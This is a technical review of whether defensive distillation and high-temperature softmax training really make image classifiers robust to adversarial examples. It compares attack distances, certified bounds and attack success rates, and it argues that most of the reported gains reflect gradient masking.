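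None of the experiments tests a genetic algorithm, which Papernot and colleagues named as a possible threat in 2015. The Boundary Attack is the most similar attack tested, since it also makes random changes and keeps the useful ones. But a genetic algorithm usually ranks its candidates by the probability of the target class. On a distilled model most candidates would score exactly zero, so the ranking could give the algorithm little guidance. An attacker could avoid this by keeping only candidates that the model already misclassifies and ranking them by their distance from the original input.

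The attacks on distilled models in this section used MNIST or similarly small tasks, and none used a distilled ImageNet model. Attacks could need many more queries on larger images. On undefended ImageNet models, HopSkipJumpAttack needed 10,000 to 20,000 queries to make good targeted examples, compared with 1,000 to 2,000 on CIFAR-10.

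## How much real robustness remains

An attack searches for adversarial examples, and its failure doesn't prove that none exist. A claim that a defence stops all attacks therefore needs a definition of robustness that doesn't depend on any particular attack.

### What resisting every attack would mean

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, give the usual definition. Take an image x of class y and a radius ε. The network is robust at x if

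zᵢ(x′) < z_y(x′) for every class i ≠ y and every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

This means no adversarial example exists within distance ε of x. If the condition holds, every attack limited to that distance fails, including attacks not yet invented. But the condition covers only one image, one radius and one way of measuring distance. No useful classifier can meet it at every radius, because a large enough change turns an image of a 7 into an image of a 1. In practice, we want to know how large the radius can be and for how many images the condition holds.

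Call the distance from an image to its nearest adversarial example the safe distance. If an attack fools the network by changing each pixel of a scanned 7 by at most 0.14, the safe distance is at most 0.14. If someone proves that no change of up to 0.03 per pixel can fool it, the safe distance is at least 0.03. Attacks therefore give upper bounds and proofs give lower bounds:

certified bound ≤ safe distance ≤ distance found by an attack

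Because a weak attack overestimates a network's robustness and a weak proof underestimates it, proving that distillation helped with a given image requires a certified bound for the distilled network that is larger than the distance at which an attack fools the undistilled one. Weaker evidence can only suggest that distillation helped.

### Distances found by attacks

Carlini and Wagner measured how far their attacks had to move the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. These are the average distances for a randomly chosen target class:

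| Distance and dataset | Without distillation | Distilled at T = 100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 16 pixels | 19 pixels | 1.2 |
| L0, CIFAR-10 | 13 pixels | 15 pixels | 1.2 |
| L2, MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 | 1.25 |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.8 |
| L-infinity, MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.1 |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 1.8 |

The ratios are similar for the easiest and hardest target classes, except for the easiest class on CIFAR-10, where the reported L-infinity distance falls from 0.0092 to 0.002. The 0.002 is probably a misprint for 0.02. The attack rounds pixels to 256 levels, so any change is at least 0.0039. Only about a fifth of the images need no change, because the network already misclassifies them, so the average can't be much below 0.003.

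Carlini and Wagner concluded that "distillation has added almost no value". This fairly describes the MNIST results, but not the CIFAR-10 results, where the L2 and L-infinity distances grew by about 80%. They also said their L-infinity attack performs about equally well on distilled networks, which is true only on MNIST.

The CIFAR-10 distances were still very small in absolute terms. An L-infinity distance of 0.023 is about six of the 256 brightness levels, up from about three. An L2 distance of 0.60 changes each of an image's 3,072 colour values by less than three levels if spread evenly. For comparison, the best adversarially trained network listed by Yu and colleagues withstood changes of up to eight levels on about two-thirds of the images.

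Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) got similar results in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, where they attacked networks with the same structure as Carlini and Wagner's. With Carlini and Wagner's attack and random targets, distillation raised the average L2 distance between an image and its adversarial example from 2.01 to 2.24 on MNIST and from 0.37 to 0.62 on CIFAR-10. With an iterated form of FGSM, the L-infinity distance rose from 0.023 to 0.032 on CIFAR-10 but fell from 0.264 to 0.238 on MNIST. The iterated attack needed 250 to 500 steps to succeed on every image against the distilled networks, compared with 50 against the undistilled ones.

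All of these distances are upper bounds, so a larger one could mean only that the attack searched less well on the distilled network. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how large such errors can be. They used Reluplex, a program that either proves no adversarial example exists within a given distance or produces one. They could find the safe distance almost exactly by repeatedly narrowing the range, but only for a very small MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units.

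Reluplex finished 38 of 90 searches on this network. In those 38, the attack's L-infinity distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. Reluplex improved on the attack's distance by about 12% on average, and in many cases by 30% or 40%. The average improvement was the same on an adversarially trained version of the network. Carlini and colleagues didn't test a distilled network. If the attack's errors there are of similar size, they could explain much of the MNIST difference but not an 80% increase on CIFAR-10.

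The CIFAR-10 boundaries therefore probably moved. One possible reason is that distillation reduced overfitting. Carlini and Wagner's undistilled CIFAR-10 network classified 98% of its training images correctly but only about 80% of new ones, while their MNIST network reached 99.5% on new images. Papernot and colleagues had hoped that soft labels would make a network fit individual images less tightly, and the CIFAR-10 network had more overfitting to reduce. But nobody in these studies tested this explanation, and distillation barely changed accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images in the original experiments.

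### How Fast-Lin certifies a distance

Lower bounds are harder to get. Exact verification is NP-hard, so the time it takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved that even approximation is hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor of about ln n of the safe L1 distance, where n is the number of units. For 3,000 units, that factor is about 8.

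Their method, Fast-Lin, gives up on such a guarantee and computes a bound that is always valid but may be far too small. It works on networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For a given image and radius ε, it goes through the network as follows:

1. Work out the lowest value l and the highest value u that the input to each unit in the first layer can take when the pixels change by up to ε.
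2. If l is zero or more, the unit passes on its input. If u is zero or less, its output is always zero. In both cases the unit behaves as a simple linear function.
3. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit could do either. Replace it with two parallel lines that enclose every possible output.
4. Use these lines to find l and u for the next layer, and continue to the logits.
5. Compute the smallest possible lead of the correct class over the target class. If it is positive, no change within ε can produce the target.

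The two lines in step 3 are

u / (u − l) · y ≤ max(y, 0) ≤ u / (u − l) · (y − l)

where y is the unit's input. If y can range from −1 to 3, the lines are 0.75y and 0.75(y + 1). At y = 0 the unit's true output is 0, but the method allows for anything from 0 to 0.75. This slack makes the calculation fast, since a linear function's extreme values within a radius follow from a simple formula. A binary search then finds the largest ε for which step 5 succeeds.

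Larger logits can't inflate this bound, since multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 100 doesn't change the sign of the smallest possible lead.

Weng and colleagues applied Fast-Lin to fully connected MNIST networks with 1,024 units per layer. They compared ordinary training, defensive distillation at T = 100, and adversarial training with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The table gives the average certified L-infinity distance:

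| Network | Target class | Undefended | Distilled | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers | Runner-up | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.147 |
| Three layers | Random | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.173 |
| Three layers | Least likely | 0.024 | 0.050 | 0.201 |
| Four layers | Runner-up | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.096 |
| Four layers | Random | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.112 |
| Four layers | Least likely | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

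The runner-up is the wrong class with the highest predicted probability, and it is usually the easiest target. Distillation increased the certified distance for the runner-up by about 50% on the three-layer network, and for the least likely class by a factor of 2.6 on the four-layer network. Adversarial training increased the distance by a factor of 8 to 14.

The evidence for adversarial training comes close to meeting the strict test. On an undefended three-layer network of the same size, an attack aimed at random targets succeeded at an average distance of 0.148. The adversarially trained network has a certified average of 0.173, so its lower bound exceeds the undefended network's upper bound. The distilled network's certified average is only 0.038, which is too low to prove an improvement. With four layers, adversarial training also fails the test, because its certified average of 0.112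 is below the undefended network's 0.130.

### Why a larger certified bound may not mean more robustness

A certified bound depends on the true safe distance and the slack in the proof. Distillation could raise the bound by reducing only the slack. For example, if fewer units can switch between zero and positive outputs within the radius, Fast-Lin replaces fewer of them with pairs of lines, and the bound rises even if the nearest adversarial example is no farther away.

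In the undefended networks, going from three layers to four lowered the distance found by the attack by only 12%, from 0.148 to 0.130, but lowered the certified distance by 63%, from 0.022 to 0.008. Most of the extra drop probably comes from looseness in the certified bound, which builds up from layer to layer. On a toy network with two layers of 20 units, the exact safe distance, computed with Reluplex, averaged 0.078, while Fast-Lin certified 0.031.

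Training can also change how easy it is to verify a network's robustness. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) trained networks to have more zero weights and fewer units that switch on or off when an image changes slightly. More zero weights alone made some intractable verification problems tractable, and reducing the switching then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

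A network's robustness has no simple relationship to how easy it is to certify. Reluplex finished 81 of 90 searches on Carlini and colleagues' adversarially trained network, compared with 38 on the undefended one. Carlini and colleagues suspected this was because fewer units were switching on or off, but they found no significant difference. Melis and colleagues, by contrast, describe adversarially trained networks as generally difficult to verify.

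The exact results also suggest that Fast-Lin can exaggerate an improvement. In the 35 searches that finished on both of Carlini and colleagues' networks, adversarial training raised the average safe distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. Fast-Lin's bounds rose by a factor of at least 8. The networks differ in size, so this isn't a direct comparison, but some of the larger increase may come from the bounds moving closer to the true distances after training. Distillation could have the same effect, which might account for all of its much smaller increase.

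A better proof method could settle this, but more computing power alone probably can't. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, used more than 22 CPU-years to find the best bounds that a large family of methods like Fast-Lin can give. These bounds did not come much closer to the distances found by attacks. Later methods get around this barrier. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a tighter way to bound each unit's output. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) reports L2 bounds that stay close to the attack results at the distances that matter. Running such a method on distilled and undistilled networks of the same shape would show how much of the increase measured by Fast-Lin is real.

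### Estimates from sampled gradients

CLEVER, the method introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, estimates a lower bound for networks that are too large for a proof. It starts from a theorem about how fast the lead of the correct class c over another class j can shrink. If L is the steepest slope of this lead anywhere near the image x, no adversarial example of class j exists within a distance of

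(z_c(x) − zⱼ(x)) / L

With a lead of 3 and a steepest slope of 2, for instance, the attacker has to move the image by at least 1.5. The theorem is sound, but nobody can check the slope at every point near an image. CLEVER computes it at 500 batches of 1,024 random points, keeps the steepest slope in each batch, and uses a statistical theory of extreme values to estimate the true maximum. These are the average scores for untargeted attacks:

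| Distance and dataset | Without distillation | Distilled |
|---|---|---|
| L2, MNIST | 0.721 | 0.865 |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 0.072 | 0.130 |
| L-infinity, MNIST | 0.057 | 0.063 |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

Weng and colleagues took the higher scores as a sign that the distilled networks really were more resilient. The scores resemble the attack results, with a small increase on MNIST and a larger one on CIFAR-10. But the L-infinity score on MNIST rose while the distance found by the iterated attack fell slightly, from 0.288 to 0.283.

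Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample adds a step to an ordinary network that rounds each pixel to one of 256 levels. The rounding hardly affects the network's answers, so its adversarial examples remain. But the output is now flat except at sudden jumps, which the random points CLEVER samples would almost never hit. CLEVER would therefore measure slopes of zero and rate the network as extremely robust. Goodfellow added that rounding errors in a computer's arithmetic can have a similar effect, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

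*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), by CLEVER's inventors Weng, Zhang and colleagues, replies that CLEVER uses logits, so a saturated softmax doesn't affect it. For rounding and similar steps, the paper proposes ignoring the step when computing the gradient, which a network's owner can do. In a test of this method on a large ImageNet network, the L2 score for a random target was 0.356 with no such step, 0.262 with coarser colours and 0.278 with JPEG compression, so the masking didn't inflate the score.

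The reply deals with the known problem in defensive distillation, although it doesn't include a test on a distilled network. The scale of the logits also cancels out of CLEVER's ratio. The reply is less convincing as a general defence of CLEVER, because the evaluator has to know what is masking the gradients before removing it.

The original results also support Goodfellow's point that the score isn't a bound. For an MNIST network whose units have a maximum output, the average L2 score for a random target was 2.57, but Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded at an average distance of 1.92. A true lower bound can't exceed the distance of an adversarial example already found. Masked gradients may be the cause, because units at their maximum stop responding to the input. The distilled networks' average scores stayed below the attack distances, which is reassuring but doesn't make the scores proofs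 of robustness.

### The size of the gain

On MNIST, any gain from distillation is too small to separate from ordinary variation. For undistilled networks of the same structure, Carlini and Wagner reported an average L2 distance of 1.76 for random targets, while Weng and colleagues reported 2.01 with the same attack. That 14% difference is about as large as the 12% to 25% gains that the two groups measured from distillation. Chance differences in training or different attack settings could explain it.

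The CIFAR-10 gain is more credible. For random targets, distillation increased the L2 and L-infinity distances that gradient-based attacks needed by roughly 30% to 80%, but increased the number of changed pixels by only about 15%. For the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients, the L2 distance rose by about half. The groups that measured these increases used closely related networks, and Brendel and colleagues trained theirs with Carlini and Wagner's code. Their agreement therefore makes the measurements more trustworthy but is little evidence about other architectures. None of the groups reported how much the distances vary between training runs of the same network.

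Both datasets also consist of very small images, so the gain on larger ones is unknown. It would have to be much greater than on CIFAR-10 to matter. On an undefended ImageNet network, Carlini and Wagner's untargeted L-infinity attack needed an average change of 0.004, or one brightness level out of 256. If distillation doubled that distance, the attack would still need an average change of only two levels.

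## What experiments show about the effect of temperature

Published experiments give different results on whether a higher training temperature makes a network more robust, depending on the attack. Attacks that rely on the class probabilities fail more often as the temperature rises. Well-run attacks that use the logits or the predicted class work about as well at T = 100 as at T = 1.

### The 2015 temperature sweep

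Papernot and colleagues trained distilled networks at nine temperatures and ran JSMA against each, with 900 attempts per network and at most 112 changed features. These are the attack's success rates:

| Training temperature | No distillation | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.89% | 91% | 82.23% | 24.67% | 6.78% | 1.34% | 1.44% | 0.45% | 1.45% | 0.45% |
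| CIFAR-10 | 87.89% | 92.78% | 87.67% | 67% | 47.56% | 18.23% | 13.23% | 9.34% | 6.23% | 5.11% |

Distillation at T = 1 uses an ordinary softmax in both rounds of training. It lowered JSMA's success rate by about five percentage points on MNIST and raised it by about five on CIFAR-10, so soft labels alone had no consistent effect. Raising the temperature lowered the success rate on both datasets. On MNIST most of the drop occurred by T = 10, while on CIFAR-10 the rate was still falling slightly at T = 100. The MNIST differences above T = 20 mean little, since 0.45% is 4 successes in 900 attempts and 1.45% is 13.

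Distillation changed accuracy only moderately. It lowered accuracy by less than 1.28 percentage points on MNIST at every temperature and by at most 1.37 points on CIFAR-10, where some temperatures raised it. Because the undistilled network misclassified only 0.49% of MNIST digits, even a small loss of accuracy was a large relative increase in errors. At T = 20, the error rate was 0.95%, almost twice as high.

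Papernot and colleagues also used JSMA to measure robustness, as the average number of features the attack had to change. This number rose with temperature. The highest figures they report are 14.08% of the pixels on MNIST, almost exactly the attack's limit, and 2.57% of the features on CIFAR-10. Because the measure comes from JSMA, it isn't independent evidence that JSMA succeeds less often at higher temperatures.

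### The same sweep with a stronger attack

Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment on MNIST, training distilled networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA again succeeded less often as the temperature rose. They then ran their own L2 attack with random target classes and measured how far it had to move each image. The correlation between temperature and average distance was −0.05, which is practically none.

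Both results can be true because JSMA's success rate depends on whether the attack can find an adversarial example, while the L2 distance estimates how close the nearest one is. A higher training temperature stretches the logits, which spoils the probabilities that JSMA uses but doesn't affect the L2 attack. Dividing the logits by T was enough to make JSMA work across the same range of temperatures, which supports this explanation.

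Rounding to zero may not explain the whole MNIST curve, however. A wrong class's probability becomes exactly zero when its logit is about 104 below the highest. At T = 5, even if distillation multiplied the logits by the full factor of 5, the gap would reach 104 only if it was about 21 in the ordinary network. JSMA's success rate had already fallen to 24.67% at that temperature. A smaller rounding error could be responsible. The correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit leads by about 17, which at T = 5 requires a lead of only about 3.5 in the ordinary network. Some software then loses part of that probability's derivative, which JSMA needs for the second of its two sums. Neither group tested this explanation.

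On MNIST, distillation at T = 100 gave a small gain, raising the average distance by 25%. If the distance doesn't depend on temperature, as the flat L2 result suggests, that increase probably comes from something else, such as the second round of training or chance. But a correlation near zero could also come from a curve that rises and then falls, and Carlini and Wagner didn't report the temperature sweep for CIFAR-10, where the evidence for a real gain is better.

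*TEAM* (2020) reports a third temperature sweep, covering both datasets. It introduces an attack that approximates a class score near the image with a quadratic function, then searches for the change that most lowers the correct class's score. As the temperature rose from 1 to 100, JSMA, FGSM, DeepFool and an iterated form of FGSM became much less effective, while the new attack had a 100% success rate at every temperature tested.

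That sweep allowed large changes, though. Its L2 limit of 3.0 is five times the average change that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on distilled CIFAR-10 networks, so the sweep wouldn't have shown a moderate gain in robustness. The L-infinity results are also hard to trust, because *TEAM* elsewhere lists average L-infinity changes above 1 for this attack on undefended MNIST networks, which is impossible for pixels between 0 and 1.

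*Robustifying deep networks for image segmentation* (2019) extends the range of temperatures to 5,000, for networks that divide an image into labelled regions. In three sets of tests, measured robustness under the strongest attack setting was 0.14, 0.27 and 0.22 higher than at T = 1. In one set, temperatures above 100 added almost nothing. Masking could produce this plateau, because once an attack has lost all its gradients, a higher temperature can't remove any more. A real improvement could also level off, so the plateau can't distinguish masking from real robustness.

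### How PGD works

The most striking recent results on temperature come from tests with projected gradient descent (PGD), the repeated form of FGSM. With a limit of ε on the change to each pixel, it works like this:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random image within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for the correct class and move every pixel by a small step η in the direction that raises the loss.
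3. If a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit. Also keep it within the valid range of brightness.
4. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps.

As a formula, one step is

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓJ(x⁽ᵏ⁾)) )

where P is the correction in step 3, called a projection. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 on the 256-level scale and the limit is 8 levels. FGSM moves it straight to 92 or 108. PGD might move it to 102, then 104, then back to 102 if the gradient changes sign on the way. Recomputing the gradient makes PGD much stronger on most networks, but if every derivative is exactly zero, the image stays where it started.

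PGD can fail for other reasons too. Croce and Hein showed that its results depend heavily on the step size. Their Auto-PGD starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or when progress has stalled. It then continues from the best image found so far. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries returns the last image, even if that image doesn't fool the network and an earlier one did. Fixing these problems doesn't help when the gradient is zero.

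### Raising the temperature without distillation

Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, trained networks on hard labels at temperatures from 0.1 to 100, then set the temperature back to 1 for testing and for the attacks. This procedure is defensive distillation without the teacher. Katzir and Elovici had already trained such networks in 2019 and found them about as resistant as distilled ones, although Xuan, Yang and Li describe the resulting robustness as a new discovery.

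Most of the tests used ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, trained from scratch. The datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The attacks were PGD with 20 steps and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W), both limited to changes of 8/255 per pixel. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly:

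| T | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, C&W | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, C&W | Tiny-ImageNet, PGD | Tiny-ImageNet, C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.05 | 0 | 27.79 | 0 | 14.32 | 0 | 23.17 |
| 0.5 | 94.17 | 0 | 16.03 | 0 | 8.44 | 0 | 19.44 |
| 1 | 94.26 | 0 | 19.19 | 0 | 11.26 | 0 | 19.09 |
| 10 | 95.41 | 0.56 | 39.79 | 0.29 | 15.33 | 2.59 | 23.88 |
| 30 | 95.26 | 91.09 | 43.35 | 68.47 | 18.81 | 49.45 | 26.50 |
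| 50 | 94.92 | 93.04 | 36.13 | 72.92 | 20.50 | 54.95 | 28.68 |
| 70 | 95.05 | 93.85 | 35.43 | 73.49 | 21.66 | 55.54 | 30.14 |
| 100 | 95.05 | 94.29 | 37.32 | 73.65 | 22.83 | 54.60 | 32.71 |

On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced the accuracy of the network trained at T = 1 to 0%, but lowered that of the network trained at T = 100 by less than a percentage point. Accuracy under C&W was also higher at T = 100, but by a much smaller margin. Xuan and colleagues got similar results with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They took a transformer already trained on a large image collection and trained it further on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under PGD rose from 0% at T = 1 to 89.07% at T = 10 and 97.87% at T = 100, while its accuracy under C&W rose only from 31.69% to 38.26%. On CIFAR-100, the transformer's accuracy under C&W was almost the same at T = 1 (31.97%) and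 T = 100 (31.84%).

Raising the temperature also had benefits that gradient masking can't explain. On unaltered CIFAR-100 images, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 74.58% at T = 1 to 78.27% at T = 30. On CIFAR-100 images with noise, blur or simulated weather, it rose from 46.47% to 50.17%. No attacker had chosen these changes, so hiding useful gradients couldn't have caused the improvement. The transformer didn't show these gains.

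Better training is a likely reason. In six runs with different random seeds at a learning rate of 0.1, networks trained on CIFAR-10 at T = 50 learned faster and ended with fewer errors than those at T = 0.5 or T = 1. But *Robustifying deep networks for image segmentation* reports that high temperatures slow training. Both can happen because dividing the logits by T makes the updates smaller, which helps if they were too large and hurts if they were already small. In the CIFAR-10 test, a lower learning rate narrowed the difference in training speed, though the network trained at T = 50 still did better.

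### The explanation from more balanced learning

Xuan and colleagues attribute the robustness to the way a high temperature spreads learning over all the wrong classes. In the last layer, each class j has a vector of weights wⱼ, and its logit measures how well the image's features match that vector. For an image of class y, the derivative of the loss with respect to the features is

(1/T) · [ Σ_{j≠y} pⱼ wⱼ − (1 − p_y) w_y ]

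Training therefore pushes the features away from each wrong class in proportion to its probability. With logits of 10 for "7", 6 for "1" and 2 for "4", about 98% of the push at T = 1 is away from "1". At T = 20 that share falls to 55%, so the network learns almost as much about the difference between a 7 and a 4 as between a 7 and a 1. This calculation holds the logits fixed, however. Once they have grown in proportion to T, the probabilities and shares are the same as in ordinary training, so the balancing should matter mainly early in training.

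In the second half of their explanation, they argue that an untargeted attack in practice moves the input towards the most probable wrong class. If the network gives all wrong classes the same probability, the gradient points towards all of them at once, and a good direction is hard to find. As evidence, they measured how far the features of CIFAR-10 test images were from each wrong class's weight vector. These distances became more equal as the temperature rose, up to a point.

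That measurement isn't enough to support the argument, because Xuan and colleagues first rescaled the distances in each network to a common range. Rescaling removes the effect of larger logits, but the probabilities at T = 1 depend on the actual differences between logits. If two wrong classes have logits 0.1 apart in an ordinary network, and training at T = 100 multiplies the gap by 100, the gap becomes 10. One class is then about 22,000 times as probable as the other, so the gradient would point almost entirely towards a single class. Even a gradient that pointed equally towards all wrong classes would lead the attack away from the correct one, so it wouldn't be useless.

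### Whether testing at T = 1 leaves gradients intact

In Xuan and colleagues' attacks at T = 1, the stretched logits saturate the probabilities, which is the same masking as in defensive distillation. They write that "attack gradients are not attenuated" because they used T = 1, but this only avoids the shrinking caused by dividing by T.

Xuan and colleagues later contradict this statement when they give two reasons for the robustness, one of which is that high-temperature training leaves the attacker with a small gradient. They also compared the logits before and after PGD. At low temperatures the attack lowered the correct class's logit and raised another, but at high temperatures the logits hardly changed. A very robust network could give this result, but so would any network if the attack had barely altered the image.

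The sudden jump in accuracy under PGD also looks like a rounding threshold. ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.56% at T = 10 to 91.09% at T = 30. If the logits grow in proportion to T, a wrong class's probability rounds to zero at T = 10 only when the ordinary lead is above about 10, but at T = 30 a lead of 3.5 is enough. Many images could have leads between these values. The logits may grow less than this. In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, the logits of a network distilled at T = 30 were only about 15 times larger than usual. With slower growth, there would still be a threshold, but at a higher temperature.

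Xuan and colleagues don't report dividing the logits by the training temperature and running PGD again, which would have been the easiest check. They do report that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 42.63% accuracy under the same PGD attack. It would be remarkable if changing one number in ordinary training gave more than twice the robustness of training on adversarial examples.

### Stronger attacks on the same kind of network

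Xuan and colleagues concede that high-temperature networks have no robustness against targeted attacks, but give no figures. They also exclude two of Croce and Hein's attacks, the one based on the difference of logits ratio and the boundary attack FAB, arguing that these choose a target class and so aren't truly untargeted. That distinction doesn't matter to an attacker, who can use either one to find any wrong answer. Both attacks also give the same result whatever the scale of the logits, so excluding them removes two of the best tests for masking.

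Figures for other attacks appear in a master's thesis by one of the co-authors. Yang (2024), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness Through Model Optimization on Clean Data*, reports the same experiments with three more attacks. These are the accuracies of ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | T = 1 | T = 10 | T = 30 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 0% | 0.56% | 91.09% | 94.29% |
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | 0% | 0.02% | 81.54% | 84.63% |
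| C&W, L2 version | 19.09% | 3.14% | 1.33% | 0.53% |
| Square Attack | 0.45% | 0.54% | 0.83% | 2.95% |

Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to a wrong answer. With the same limit of 8/255 as PGD, it reduced the accuracy of the network trained at T = 100 to 2.95%, so the 94.29% under PGD overstates the robustness by more than 91 points. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 1.04% under Square Attack and 73.65% under PGD. The transformers trained at T = 100 had an accuracy under Square Attack of 3.08% on CIFAR-10 and 0.53% on CIFAR-100.

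Auto-PGD did somewhat better than PGD, but it used the same loss, so saturated probabilities affected it too. Pintor and colleagues also found, on a distilled network, that a better optimiser can't make up for an unsuitable loss.

These results also account for much of the gain under the L-infinity version of C&W. At T = 1, PGD fooled ResNet-50 on every CIFAR-10 image within the limit, yet C&W left 19.19% accuracy, so C&W must have missed adversarial examples that PGD found. At T = 100, C&W left 37.32% accuracy while Square Attack lowered it to 2.95%, so C&W missed even more. The rise from 19.19% to 37.32% therefore reflects C&W becoming less effective. The 37.32% figure may belong to T = 150, because Yang's detailed results list it there and give 35.43% for T = 100, but the difference is too small to matter.

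In the L2 version of C&W the trend reverses, and high-temperature ResNet-50 networks look more fragile. The scale of the logits may explain this too. Yang appears to have set the attack's constant c to 0.01, and multiplying the logits by 100 has the same effect as raising c to 1. The attack then puts more weight on fooling the network and less on keeping the change small. At T = 0.1, where the logits should be smaller than usual, the network kept 83.18% accuracy. Searching for the best c, as Carlini and Wagner did, should remove most of this trend. The transformers didn't show the same steady fall in accuracy, so other settings probably mattered too.

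Xuan and colleagues also combined temperature with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They divided the logits by T in the loss for unaltered images but kept T = 1 in the loss for adversarial examples. Accuracy under PGD fell from 42.63% at T = 1 to 40.95% at T = 10, then rose to 49.16% at T = 70. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.67% to 84.28% over the whole range. This gain under PGD is more believable than a jump from 0% to 94%, but they tested no other attack. Dividing the logits by T also shrinks the training signal from unaltered images, so the improvement may come from giving adversarial examples more weight.

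### Telling real gains from masking

A real gain in robustness should appear under attacks that aren't affected by the scale of the logits. An apparent gain from masking should appear only under attacks that are affected by the scale, and should disappear when the attacker corrects for it. The results at high temperatures mostly fit masking. JSMA, FGSM and PGD fail at high temperatures, but robustness to Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack showed no trend with temperature on MNIST, and robustness to Square Attack showed almost none on CIFAR-10. FGSM examples made on a substitute model also worked at all three temperatures tested.

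Changing the scale of a model's logits can produce this pattern without any change in training. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) describes an experiment that multiplied one model's logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. The model's decisions stayed the same, but its accuracy under PGD changed markedly. Models trained at different temperatures therefore need to be compared at the same logit scale before an apparent gain from a higher temperature can be credited to the training.

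Attackers sometimes need to multiply the logits rather than divide them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examines a defence that gives some training images more weight than others. Multiplying the logits by 10 improved the attack on this defence. A tester who doesn't know the right factor should try both multiplying and dividing.

Correcting the scale of the logits may also remove only part of the masking. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence whose largest logit was usually near 0 while the others were near −200, which reminded them of distillation. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. They took the attack's improvement as a warning sign, since rescaling shouldn't help an attack, and concluded that they needed a different loss to break the defence. If division makes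 an attack more successful, the original test was unreliable, but the new accuracy may still overstate the model's robustness.

Square Attack's results may reflect a small real gain. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.45% at T = 1 to 2.95% at T = 100 and 6.17% at T = 150, which could mean that the decision boundaries were slightly more distant or only that the search was harder. The limit of 8/255, about 0.031, is also too large to reveal a gain of the size found in earlier tests. Carlini and Wagner's average L-infinity distance on CIFAR-10 was below this limit both with and without distillation. If an attack succeeds on nearly every image in both cases, its success rate won't show such a difference. Measuring the smallest successful change at each temperature could show it, but on CIFAR-10 only the 2015 sweep did this, and it used JSMA, which masking disrupts.

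## Ways of choosing the temperature

The oldest rule is to choose a temperature near the point where raising it further gives little extra protection, while keeping accuracy on unaltered images high. It comes from the 2015 sweep, in which JSMA's success rate fell as the temperature rose and then levelled off. Papernot and colleagues called the bend in this curve the elbow, and they suggested T = 20 for their MNIST network.

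### The elbow and the 1/N explanation

Papernot and colleagues attributed the elbow to the flattening of the softmax. With N classes, the highest class probability can't fall below 1/N, so raising the temperature makes little difference once the probability is near that value. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the minimum is 0.1. Their network's highest probability averaged 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40, where they placed the elbow.

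This explanation doesn't fit the sweep well. On CIFAR-10, JSMA's success rate fell from 9.34% at T = 40 to 5.11% at T = 100, although the highest probability could fall only about 0.01 further.

The two elbows also come in the wrong order. Suppose one of ten logits leads nine equal ones. The highest probability falls to 0.11 at a temperature of about 30 if it is 0.72 at T = 1, and at about 64 if it is 0.99. The MNIST models were more confident, at nearly 99%, so their elbow should have come later, but it came earlier, at about T = 20. Gradient masking predicts this order, because a network with larger gaps between its logits needs them scaled up less before its probabilities round to 0 or 1. The two tasks differ in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive.

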